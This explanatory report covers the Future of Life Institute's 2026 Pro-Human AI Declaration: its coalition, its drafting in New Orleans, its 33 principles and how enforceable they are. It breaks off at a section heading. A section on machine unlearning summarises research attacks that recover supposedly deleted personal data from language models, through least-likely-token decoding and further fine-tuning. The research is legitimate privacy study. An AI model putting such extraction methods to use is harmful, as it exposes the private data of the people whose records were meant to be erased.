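# The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

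## What the declaration is and who issued it

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a public statement of 33 principles on how companies and governments should develop, sell and control artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published it on 4 March 2026 with a coalition of conservatives, progressives, labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers. Members of the coalition had met in New Orleans in January to ratify the text. The declaration has five themes: human control over AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of childhood, family and other parts of human life, individual freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. Each has six or seven short principles, with names such as "Off-Switch" and "No AI Monopolies".

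The signers have little in common politically. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's launch release, lists both Steve Bannon, once chief strategist to President Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Barack Obama. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists working on AI. The organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the progressive group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the main US union federation.

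The declaration is not binding. It is not a law, a treaty or an industry code, and no agency enforces it. According to FLI's PDF of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signers agree with the "spirit" of the principles, which leaves them free to object to particular wording. The Project Liberty Institute attached a note to its signature saying that some provisions on liability and on competition between AI firms still needed elaboration. The organisers want to create political pressure. In its petition *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō invites the public to add their names and promises that the organisers will deliver the result to policymakers and company executives.

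### Terms in the principles

The signers want civil and criminal liability, or legal responsibility, for harm caused by AI. Developers (the firms that build a system) and deployers (the firms that put it to use) would have to compensate people hurt by defects or inadequate safety controls. In the most serious cases, executives would face criminal penalties, which can include fines or prison.

Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The signers want no AI system ever to have it. If an AI system could itself be held liable, the company behind it might try to avoid liability.

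In this report, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all intellectual tasks. The declaration calls for prohibiting superintelligence but does not define it. FLI had published two slightly different definitions a few months earlier, both for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which it organised in October 2025. The statement's background note refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets the threshold at "most cognitive tasks". A system could meet the lower threshold well before the higher one, so anyone writing the prohibition into law would have to choose between them.

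### The preamble and the "race to replace"

FLI alone wrote the preamble, two paragraphs of argument that come before the principles. It signed the preamble in the PDF, and its page for the New Orleans meeting also credits the preamble to FLI. The declaration's public website has the same paragraphs but omits the signature and the line about the "spirit" of the principles. A visitor could easily think the coalition wrote the preamble together.

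FLI argues that humanity has reached a fork in the road. One path is what it calls a race to replace, in which AI takes over from people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs, and then in decision-making, while power gathers in institutions that answer to nobody. FLI expects damage to national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy, childhood, family, faith and community, a list broad enough to give every part of the coalition a stake. It adds that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity itself. The preamble doesn't name anyone in this fringe, but the PDF ends with two bare web links, one of them to a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about humans merging with machines. This is presumably the sort of thing FLI had in mind.

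On the other path, people keep control of AI and use it as a tool that extends what they can do. FLI expects "unprecedented health and prosperity" from trustworthy tools and is not asking for less technology. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, made the same distinction to reporters at the launch. In Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), he praised AI's "incredible opportunities" but objected to a handful of companies that openly say they want to build superintelligence, which by definition could replace every human job.

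Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, drew this contrast before the coalition existed. In his essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025), he argued that society should "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). In an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he described the AI race as several races: for people's attention, for their emotional attachment, for the automation of their work, and for superintelligence. As an alternative to AGI and superintelligence, he proposed AI built for a definite purpose, with human control, legal liability and limits on access.

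The fork works well as a slogan but is harder to use as a test for a particular product. Software that lets one paralegal do the work of four amplifies that paralegal and replaces the other three, and the preamble contains no rule for deciding which path such software belongs to. The most common uses of AI at work probably fall between the two paths.

### The Future of Life Institute

FLI's board members founded it in May 2014 and held the launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to FLI's *Our history*. It aims to ensure that powerful new technologies benefit life and do not lead to "extreme large-scale risks", according to *Our mission*. These risks include nuclear war, military uses of AI, and advanced AI in general. FLI makes research grants, presses governments for regulation, produces films and advertising, and holds meetings.

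The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025 and takes no money from governments or AI companies, according to FLI's *Finances*. *Finances* lists Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as its biggest donor by far. He made it a very large gift in 2021. Nearly all of FLI's 2025 revenue came through a related non-profit, the Lightcone Foundation, according to FLI's audited *Financial Statements*. Buterin has no part in FLI's decisions. He has said he disagrees with its recent emphasis on political action, as the crypto news writer Ergin reported in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy*.

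Two physicists, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, lead FLI. Tegmark, a native of Stockholm, is a professor at MIT, according to SCAI's conference biography *Max TEGMARK* (2025). Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has worked mostly on cosmology, and helped create the forecasting website Metaculus, according to FLI's *Anthony Aguirre*. In October 2025 FLI still listed Tegmark as president and Aguirre as executive director. By the launch of the declaration, Aguirre was president and chief executive, and Tegmark was founder and chair.

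### From Asilomar to the declaration

FLI has organised open letters for most of its existence. Three of them led up to the declaration, each with a different audience and a different request.

FLI first addressed the AI field itself. In January 2017 it brought researchers from universities and companies together with economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar, a conference ground in California. They produced 23 principles, which FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups under research, ethics and longer-term issues. According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed. The signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI whose money had paid for FLI's first research grants. The principles were meant for the profession to adopt for itself. For example, teams should cooperate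 so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and funders should pay for research on keeping AI beneficial. California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in 2018.

The declaration repeats some wording from the 2017 Asilomar principles almost unchanged. "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" appears in both. The declaration also keeps the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and adds that they should be able to find out who is responsible.

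On the most advanced systems, though, FLI's position has hardened a great deal. One of the 2017 Asilomar principles called for strict safety and control measures on systems designed for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. The 2026 declaration says that nobody should design systems able to improve themselves autonomously. The last Asilomar principle accepted superintelligence, provided that its developers served widely shared ideals and all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. The declaration calls for superintelligence to be prohibited by default.

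The first step in that direction was FLI's letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with commensurate care, and complained that nobody was doing so. The letter directly asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the OpenAI model released shortly before, for at least six months. They were to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and if they would not pause, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI and asked whether we should develop minds that might "obsolete and replace us", both early versions of themes in the declaration. It drew 31,810 signatures. Musk signed it and then founded his own AI laboratory, xAI, as Dawn noted in its report on the declaration.

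After addressing the laboratories, FLI addressed the general public with the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025, although FLI's website now shows a date in March 2026 on the press release. The statement is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Unlike a six-month pause, the prohibition would have no fixed end date. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined this time by Bannon, Beck, Rice, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. By August 2026 FLI's website showed 134,015 signatures, more than four times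 the total for the pause letter.

The signers did not quite agree on whether the sentence they had signed called for a ban. One, a scientist writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell, whom Hardin quoted in the press release, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures first. The sentence supports both readings because it contains a prohibition and the terms for lifting it. Both the sentence and the declaration leave open who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, and how much public support would count as strong.

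Most of the well-known names on the declaration had already signed in October. In 2026 FLI added membership organisations and a much longer list of demands, many of them about products already on sale, such as chatbots that children use. It had hired staff for this purpose, and FLI's *Our people* lists a faith liaison and a labour outreach specialist. It was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, under the title "Protect What's Human".

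The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety advocates, who had long worked through laboratories, think tanks and the federal government, had begun to appeal to ordinary people. It cited research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals working on AI safety, in which the public ranked human extinction or similar catastrophe lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The preamble describes people being replaced as companions and then as workers, which closely fits that ranking. The Seismic Foundation also signed the declaration, so it is not a neutral source, but its finding would explain why a document from an institute best known for warning of catastrophe contains so much about family and work.

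One of the declaration's 33 principles repeats the demand of October 2025 with a small change. The earlier condition was a scientific consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely and controllably, whereas the declaration's is a consensus that it *can* be. The drafters may not have intended a difference in meaning. Read literally, though, the newer condition is weaker, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists without agreeing that the companies racing to build superintelligence would use it.

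## How the coalition was assembled and the text agreed

FLI spent months building the coalition, mostly in private. Tegmark sounded out possible members, and FLI tested the idea at a small meeting in Manhattan. A series of workshops produced a draft, and about 90 people met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it. FLI published the text five weeks later.

Almost all the evidence about this process comes from FLI or from people who signed. Nguyen (2026) interviewed several of them for The Verge in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. NBC News also covered the drafting in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026). The NBC reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from FLI. NBC disclosed this and said neither organisation had any input into the story.

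### Invitations, a trial meeting and the workshops

The participants who spoke to Nguyen said Tegmark had invited them. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), said her union had spent "a lot of time talking to him" over several months. She found FLI's outlook very close to the guardrails the AFT had already proposed for AI in schools. She joined mostly for tactical reasons. The AFT could press lawmakers on child safety alone, but she thought lawmakers would be much more nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some conservatives pressed them too.

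Tegmark was also recruiting on the right. He invited Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* programme and now a senior fellow at the campaign group Humans First, to a meeting in Manhattan. Nguyen calls the meeting a proof of concept but does not give its date or guest list. FLI presumably wanted to see whether people from opposed camps could agree on anything before paying to bring together a much larger group.

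Hardin says the coalition wrote the declaration at "multiple in-person workshops". The Manhattan meeting may have been one of them. NBC News describes FLI as the convenor and facilitator, and credits the drafting to a coalition that included the Congress of Christian Leaders, the AFT and the Progressive Democrats of America. Weingarten helped with the draft but could not get to New Orleans.

Neither account links any principle to a particular organisation, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. But FLI wrote the preamble, and several principles closely follow the wording of its Asilomar principles and its Statement on Superintelligence.

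### The meeting in New Orleans

The New Orleans meeting, held at a Marriott hotel, almost certainly ran from 26 to 28 January. FLI organised it and gives those dates on its event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and in its PDF of the text. Ekō's petition, also called *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, dates the PDF to 28 January and links to a copy in FLI's January upload folder. Nguyen places the meeting in early January.

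None of the guests knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen doesn't report FLI's reason for this, but a union official who learned in advance that someone from *War Room* would be there might have stayed away, or come under pressure from colleagues to do so.

The meeting also ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A guest could therefore concede a point to a political opponent without being publicly identified. But outsiders cannot find out who objected to which principle, or what anybody gave up to reach agreement.

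FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events on AI and society, she had seen corporate interests come to dominate because of the companies' size and funding. For New Orleans, FLI chose people from civil society organisations instead.

This was a sharp break from the 2017 Asilomar principles, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported. Aguirre told Nguyen that the declaration was not an attempt to redo those principles. He said that former colleagues now ran large corporations that were racing each other to AGI, and that they had the backing of the US government, the one institution that might have restrained them.

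In practice, FLI seems to have excluded the large AI developers but not all AI companies. Its participant list includes Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety start-up Conjecture, and John McElligott, who runs a small firm, Servitium AI. Both signed the declaration. Leahy also advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, so he was unlikely to be there to defend the industry.

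Javorsky had a good reason for the exclusion, but it left nobody at the meeting with the job of explaining what a principle would require of a company with hundreds of millions of users, or which safety tests are feasible. Objections on these points would have slowed the meeting but might have made the principles more precise.

### What the guests discussed

Marianna Richardson, communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, published a detailed account of the discussions under the same title as Aguirre's essay, *Keep The Future Human*. Richardson signed the declaration, but she is not on FLI's participant list. Aguirre is the only speaker she identifies.

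Aguirre opened the meeting by telling the guests that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. He described the industry's course as a "race to replace" and argued that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it to whoever built it. He asked for principles that could steer AI towards human flourishing, and wanted a declaration by the end of the meeting.

The guests discussed whether AI would concentrate or distribute wealth and power, whether it would improve or erode human dignity, and how it would affect personal agency, freedom and privacy. The declaration has a theme for each of these three questions. Some of its principles also resemble arguments Richardson reports. For example, guests worried that giving chatbots legal protection for speech would blur the line between persons and machines, and the declaration rejects legal personhood for AI.

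Guests also talked about reviving manufacturing and about AI drawing investment away from fields such as biotechnology, but the declaration mentions neither. Allen told Nguyen that the group quickly agreed that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons. The published text bars AI from controlling weapons of mass destruction. It has no principle on other weapons, although its general demand for human control could cover them.

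The guests probably reviewed a draft rather than composing one. According to FLI's event page, the programme began with an afternoon check-in and an evening reception, which would leave at most two working days for more than 30 principles. Richardson says the declaration was introduced at the end of the conference. Allen's remarks also suggest that most of the writing came earlier. He told Nguyen he was surprised at how fast the room agreed, but he told NBC News that the declaration was "the product of painstaking consensus". Both can be true if the painstaking work happened in the workshops.

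### Who came and who signed

Nguyen wrote in March that the list of attendees was private, but FLI's event page now has one. It contains exactly 100 names in alphabetical order and stops at "Tan", just before Tegmark's name would appear, so it is probably incomplete. Twelve of the 100 worked for FLI and six for Worldview Studio, which handled logistics and design. The other 82 were guests, which is consistent with Nguyen's figure of about 90 if the list is missing a few names from the end of the alphabet.

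At least 20 of the 82 guests came from groups that work mainly on AI safety or AI policy, easily the largest block. Others included parents who campaign on online harms, youth organisers, clergy and religious scholars, academics, philanthropic funders and staff of progressive advocacy groups. Only one guest came from a union body, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, and four came from plainly conservative organisations.

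The table compares FLI's participant list with the organisations on the declaration's public website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as of December 2026. It is not exhaustive.

| Type of organisation | On the participant list and signed | On the participant list but did not sign as an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy | Encode, PauseAI, CivAI, Evitable | Center for AI Safety, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Institute for Law & AI |
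| Parents and young people | Parents RISE!, Design It For Us, Young People's Alliance | ParentsTogether, Plan International USA |
| Faith | Faith Matters, Organized Intelligence | The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, Shalom Hartman Institute |
| Conservative policy and media | None | Heritage Foundation, *American Affairs*, *War Room* |
| Progressive and civil liberties | Progressive Democrats of America, Common Cause, TechEquity | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Electronic Privacy Information Center, Roosevelt Institute |
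| Labour | AFL-CIO Tech Institute | None |
| Funders | Project Liberty | Omidyar Network, Berggruen Institute |

Omidyar Network chief executive Mike Kubzansky, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daniel Bring of *American Affairs* signed personally, though their organisations are missing from the website. The Heritage Foundation, the ACLU, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Roosevelt Institute and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints are also missing, as are the people they sent.

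These absences do not necessarily mean rejection, because large organisations often need a board's approval to sign anything, and some of the guests were researchers or analysts who may have had no authority to commit their employers. Still, the fact that a Heritage or ACLU employee was in New Orleans is not evidence that either organisation supports the declaration.

### What the 94% figure can show

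According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved the least popular principle in the declaration. If all of the 90 or so people present voted, five or six opposed it. Nguyen does not identify the principle or report how many people voted, and it is unclear whether FLI's staff voted.

The figure is very weak evidence of opinion among people who did not attend. FLI chose the guests and looked for people already worried about AI. It did not invite those most likely to object. Representatives of several organisations had also helped write the text they were voting on.

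The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article aimed at conservatives, calls the gatherings "carefully engineered". That fairly describes the guest list, and FLI has been open about excluding industry. Javorsky told Nguyen that agreement among civil society groups needs to be checked against the views of "real people". FLI commissioned a voter poll for that purpose, conducted on 19 and 20 February, according to its *New Poll* (2026).

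A more modest claim would be that the left and the right agreed with each other. Allen's surprise at the speed of agreement is some evidence for this, since he had no obvious reason to flatter the progressives present. The percentage adds less than one might expect, because only four of the 82 guests came from plainly conservative organisations. All four could have voted against the same principle and it could still have received more than 94% support. Nothing suggests that this happened, and some of the religious guests may have been conservatives too, but the overall figure cannot rule it out. A breakdown of the votes by political camp would be much more informative.

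The wording also made agreement easier. Under "Shared Prosperity", for instance, the declaration states that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly". A Heritage researcher and a Progressive Democrat can both approve of that even if they disagree about taxes, wages and welfare. Voters did not have to choose between two goals they supported.

Even so, the result was useful to FLI, which had brought together people who normally campaign against each other and found 33 statements that nearly all of them would accept. Javorsky told Nguyen that she kept hearing the same argument during the meeting, that if the guests got AI wrong, they would not get to debate their other differences.

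### Why some reports say 34 principles

The draft on FLI's event page has 34 principles because it lists "Capability Honesty" twice, under human control and under corporate accountability. This principle requires AI companies to describe their systems' abilities and limits accurately. FLI's PDF and the public website list it only under human control, for a total of 33. Hardin's launch release also gives 33.

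Some press reports nevertheless give the number as 34. The draft is the likely source, although this is an inference from comparing the texts. Apart from the duplicate, the draft's principles differ from the published ones only in details such as capitalization and punctuation. FLI could have updated the event page after the meeting, so the close match does not prove that the guests made no changes to the text.

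### What a signature means

The line in FLI's PDF about the "spirit" of the principles also appears above the draft on the event page. The line means someone could sign even if they thought criminal penalties for executives go too far, or that a rule on labelling AI-generated content would be unworkable.

This flexibility probably made so broad a coalition possible, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what a signer thinks about any single principle. Bannon's and Rice's signatures show that both accept the general direction of the text, but not that both would vote for a bill to prohibit superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which both had also signed, is better evidence on that point.

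Organisations could also add their own qualifications, as the Project Liberty Institute did. FLI initially told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed, but later corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute.

The meaning of a signature has become less precise since the launch. In March, more than 40 organisations, according to NBC News, and well over 100 individuals backed the declaration. By December the public website listed roughly 300 organisations and 900 individuals, though some entries were repeated, including one Brazilian professor who appears four times. People who sign through the website's endorsement form may never have seen the line about the "spirit" of the principles.

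The later signers are also very different from the guests in New Orleans. They include students, a bus driver, a 12-year-old boy and many small-business owners. A few list Google, Google DeepMind or Meta as their employer. FLI kept the industry out of the drafting but lets people who work in it sign.

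## The five themes and 33 principles

All but one of the principles are a single sentence, and the longest has 35 words. The table paraphrases the text on the public website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. "Companies" means developers and deployers together. Many principles do not name who must act. For those, the table gives the party best placed to act, which is sometimes a matter of judgement.

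| Theme | Principle | What it asks for | Addressed to | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeping Humans in Charge | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable | People keep control and decide what to hand over to AI | Governments, companies | must; should |
| | Meaningful Human Control | People can understand, steer, forbid and overrule AI | Companies | should |
| | No Superintelligence Race | No superintelligence before scientists agree on safety and the public supports it | Governments | should be prohibited |
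| | Off-Switch | Operators can shut powerful systems down quickly | Developers | must |
| | No Reckless Architectures | No AI that copies or improves itself, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction | Developers | must not |
| | Independent Oversight | Outside review before anyone builds highly autonomous AI that may be hard to control | Governments, developers | require |
| | Capability Honesty | Accurate accounts of what systems can and cannot do | Companies | must |
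| 2. Avoiding Concentration of Power | No AI Monopolies | No AI monopoly that gathers power and shuts out rivals | Governments | must |
| | Shared Prosperity | Many people gain from the wealth AI creates | Governments | should |
| | No Corporate Welfare | No bailouts and no exemptions from regulation | Governments | should not |
| | Genuine Value Creation | Developers work on real problems | Developers | should |
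| | Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | Democratic support before AI transforms work or society | Governments, companies | require |
| | Avoid Societal Lock-In | Humanity keeps its future choices open | Developers | must not |
| 3. Protecting the Human Experience | Defense of Family and Community Bonds | AI does not displace family, friends or congregations | AI system | should not |
| | Child Protection | No exploiting children through emotional attachment | Companies | must not |
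| | Right to Grow | No stunting of children's development | Companies | should not |
| | Pre-Deployment Safety Testing | Tests of chatbots for mental-health and other harms before release | Developers | must |
| | Bot-or-Not Labeling | Labels on AI content that could pass for human work | Companies | must |
| | No Deceptive Identity | AI admits that it is a machine and not a professional | AI system | should |
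| | No Behavioral Addiction | AI does not hook users by flattery or manipulation | AI system | should not |
| 4. Human Agency and Liberty | No AI Personhood | No legal personhood for AI, and no AI built to deserve it | Governments, developers | must not; should not |
| | Trustworthiness | AI is open, answerable, reliable and free of corrupt interests | AI system | must |
| | Liberty | AI leaves speech, worship, association and personal freedom intact | AI system | must not |
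| | Data Rights and Privacy | People can see, correct and delete their data | Companies | should |
| | Psychological Privacy | No exploiting data on users' moods and mental states | AI system | should not |
| | Avoiding Enfeeblement | AI makes its users more capable | Developers | should |
| 5. Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | No Liability Shield | Deployers cannot escape responsibility by blaming the AI | Governments | must not |
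| | Developer Liability | Companies answer for defects, false claims and weak safety controls | Companies | "bear" liability |
| | Personal Liability | Criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases | Governments | should |
| | Independent Safety Standards | Outside standards and strict oversight | Governments | shall |
| | No Regulatory Capture | No undue influence for AI companies over their own rules | Governments | must not |
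| | Failure Transparency | People can find out why AI did harm and who is responsible | Companies | should |
| | AI Loyalty | AI doing a doctor's, lawyer's or adviser's work owes the same duties | AI system | must |

### How much of this could become law

Thirteen of the 33 principles use "must", fourteen use "should", and two use both. The other four use "require", "shall" or a statement that companies "bear" liability.

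The declaration's choice between "must" and "should" does not depend on how serious the subject is. It uses "should" for the conditional prohibition of superintelligence, criminal penalties for executives, and chatbots disclosing that they are machines, but says companies "must" label AI-written articles. This seems accidental, since the coalition asked its members to accept only the spirit of the text and had little reason to make the verbs consistent across 33 principles. But a legislator who copied them into a bill would create duties and recommendations more or less at random.

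Seven principles place the duty on the AI system itself, but under No AI Personhood, no AI system could ever hold a legal duty. If a chatbot flatters someone into compulsive use, a court cannot fine the chatbot and needs a company to hold responsible. Developer Liability mentions both the firm that trained the model and the one that put it into an app, but the declaration does not divide responsibility between them.

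A court can apply a rule only if it can tell who owes the duty and whether they have met it. By that test, five or six principles could go into a statute with little redrafting. A legislature could enact the first half of No AI Personhood with one line providing that no court or agency may recognise an AI system as a legal person. The ban on bailouts is nearly as simple. No Liability Shield would stop a deployer from using "the AI did it" as a defence. Bot-or-Not Labeling covers content that people could "reasonably" mistake for human work, and courts routinely apply tests of reasonableness. Pre-Deployment Safety Testing lists several harms to test for, though it sets no pass mark.

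In FLI's launch release, Hardin cited three principles as examples, and two of them, on personhood and labelling, belong to this group. The third would impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems", but no other principle specifies which systems those are, so a legislature would first have to define what is prohibited.

A larger number of principles state a real rule but don't set the threshold at which it applies. Off-Switch applies to "powerful" systems and Independent Oversight to "highly autonomous" ones. Lawmakers could define these terms by computing power, number of users or test results, and each definition would cover different companies. Most of the lobbying over a bill based on these principles would probably be about where to set the thresholds.

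The remaining principles state values. Nobody could sue over Genuine Value Creation, and a government could claim to have achieved Shared Prosperity under almost any tax system. Such principles can still be politically useful. Ekō hopes its petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, will give lawmakers a "political mandate" for new laws, and a mandate can be much vaguer than a law.

### Trustworthiness, enfeeblement, liberty and psychological privacy

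The Trustworthiness principle combines four different demands, including reliability, transparency and accountability. Engineers can measure a system's reliability by counting its errors on a defined task. Its transparency depends on what the company publishes. Accountability ordinarily means that somebody stands to lose money, a job or their freedom. Software cannot be accountable in that sense, so this demand has to fall on the people behind it.

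The remaining demand, that AI be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests", is the most unusual and the hardest to apply. Every commercial AI product serves the seller's private interest, and the signers evidently don't object to that, so "perverse" must mean something worse than ordinary profit. Examples might be a shopping assistant that recommends whatever pays its maker the highest commission, or a chatbot that a government has trained to deny the government's crimes. A legislature could deal with the shopping assistant by making companies disclose payments that affect a system's answers. AI Loyalty already includes a duty to disclose conflicts of interest, but only in professions such as medicine and law.

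Whether a system satisfies Avoiding Enfeeblement depends on how it affects people over time. A translation app spares a tourist from learning Portuguese, which most people would call empowering, but a language student who relied on the same app for a year might learn less. The principle concerns how developers *design* a system, so a company could argue that it had designed for empowerment whatever the result. Regulators could instead compare how well regular users and non-users do a task without the tool after several months. That would take long trials, and somebody would still have to decide which lost skills matter. The principle also protects only users, not workers who lose their jobs to a system that someone else operates.

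Under the Liberty principle, AI must not curtail individual freedom, speech, religious practice or association. This goes further than the free-speech guarantee in the US constitution, which restrains governments but generally not private companies. Read literally, the principle covers both a police force that uses face recognition to identify protesters and a social network whose AI filter deletes lawful posts. Signers from different camps could each support it with only one of these cases in mind.

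AI can also restrict speech without anyone deleting anything. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Developers train models on huge amounts of text copied automatically from websites. People who know this may feel watched and start to censor themselves, partly because a model with web search might help to identify those who meant to speak anonymously. Nobody in this example has forbidden anyone to speak, so it is hard to say who would have broken the principle.

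Psychological Privacy bans exploiting data about people's mental states. "Exploit" presumably means using the data against the person's interest, such as offering a paid upgrade to a user who sounds lonely. A ban on any use of the data would conflict with other parts of the declaration. The signers want developers to test whether chatbots make a crisis worse, and a chatbot can hardly handle a crisis that it cannot recognise.

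A system usually has to infer users' moods from what they write and when they write it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from handling health data unless a specific exception applies. That prohibition covers a diagnosis of depression but might not cover a guess that somebody is lonely. The principle would add some protection here because it covers emotional states whether or not they amount to an illness.

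### Deleting a person from an AI model

Data Rights and Privacy is the most concrete of the five principles and faces the hardest technical problem. It would let people access and correct their personal data, and delete it from active systems, AI training sets and "derived inferences".

Suppose a woman discovers that a chatbot will give out her home address, which the developer copied from an old forum post. She asks the developer to delete it. Removing one item from a training set is straightforward, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), provided the developer has found it. But the address may also appear on other pages. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it practically impossible to find every piece of private information in a web-sized collection.

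Deleting the post also leaves the chatbot unchanged. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one and adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce the error. Each text affects many parameters, which many other texts also affect, so the finished model has no row that holds the woman's address. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) describes personal data as "absorbed" in the parameters, from which people may still be able to extract it.

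The declaration does not make clear whether her right would cover the model. A model in daily use might count as an "active system", and she could then insist that the developer change it. Otherwise, the developer could comply fully by deleting the post and leaving the model unchanged. The signers probably intended the right to cover the model, but a statute would have to settle the point.

Derived inferences are even harder to delete. Companies store some as records, such as a note in an advertising profile that someone is probably pregnant, and can delete those like any other record. But a model can also produce an inference on the spot. The EDPB warns that models may infer new facts about a person by combining that person's data with data about others. Even if the developer removed every trace of the woman, the model might still infer her income from her street and occupation, using a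 pattern learnt from her neighbours' data, which she has no right to delete.

#### Retraining and unlearning

Training a new model from scratch on everything except the deleted data is certain to work. Researchers treat this as the gold standard, but it costs far too much to repeat for modern language models, according to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026). A developer could save up deletion requests and apply them when it trains its next model, but the woman's address would stay in the old model until then.

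Machine unlearning is a substitute that takes fewer resources. Engineers modify the existing model so that it behaves as though it had never seen the data. Some methods only intercept the question or adjust the answer. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods leave the original parameters unchanged, so the information remains in the model.

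Other methods change the parameters. Ordinary training lowers the model's error, and a typical unlearning algorithm raises it again on the examples that the model should forget, known as the forget set. To avoid wrecking the model, the algorithm also tries to preserve its performance on a sample of other data, the retain set. In simplified form, it searches for parameters that maximise:

average error on the forget set + λ × performance preserved on the retain set

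The developer chooses λ, the weight given to the second goal. If λ is too small, the model may lose abilities unrelated to the deleted data.

Hu and colleagues tested five methods of this kind. They invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They trained a language model to memorise 6,400 questions and answers about these people and then made it "forget" some of them. After one method, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense.

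The researchers then looked at the model's scores for possible next letters and digits, and picked the *least* likely one at each step. This recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes. The algorithm had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the ranking, where anyone who knew how it worked could find them.

The 97% is the highest figure the paper highlights, not an average. The attack requires access to the model's internal scores, which someone who had downloaded the model would have but an ordinary chatbot user would not. Hu and colleagues describe their attack as simple and far from the best possible, so a determined attacker might do better.

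Chen and colleagues compared 19 methods, partly on a public archive of about 500,000 emails from the failed energy company Enron. They tried to recover personal details by asking the model directly, by putting a few examples in the prompt and by training the model a little further. Most methods had mainly changed the model's final layers and left the information in earlier ones, so further training could bring it back. The researchers' own method works on several layers at once, but an attacker could still recover about 30% of the details. In 2025, Łucki and colleagues similarly recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge through several kinds of attack.

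On this evidence, unlearning can often stop a chatbot from giving out an address when asked, which is most of what the woman wants, but it does not yet justify a legal promise that the address is gone. A developer can honestly promise to delete the post from its training set, block the address in the chatbot's answers, and leave it out of the next model it trains from scratch. A workable statute would probably require those three things and set a deadline for the last.

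#### What European law already requires

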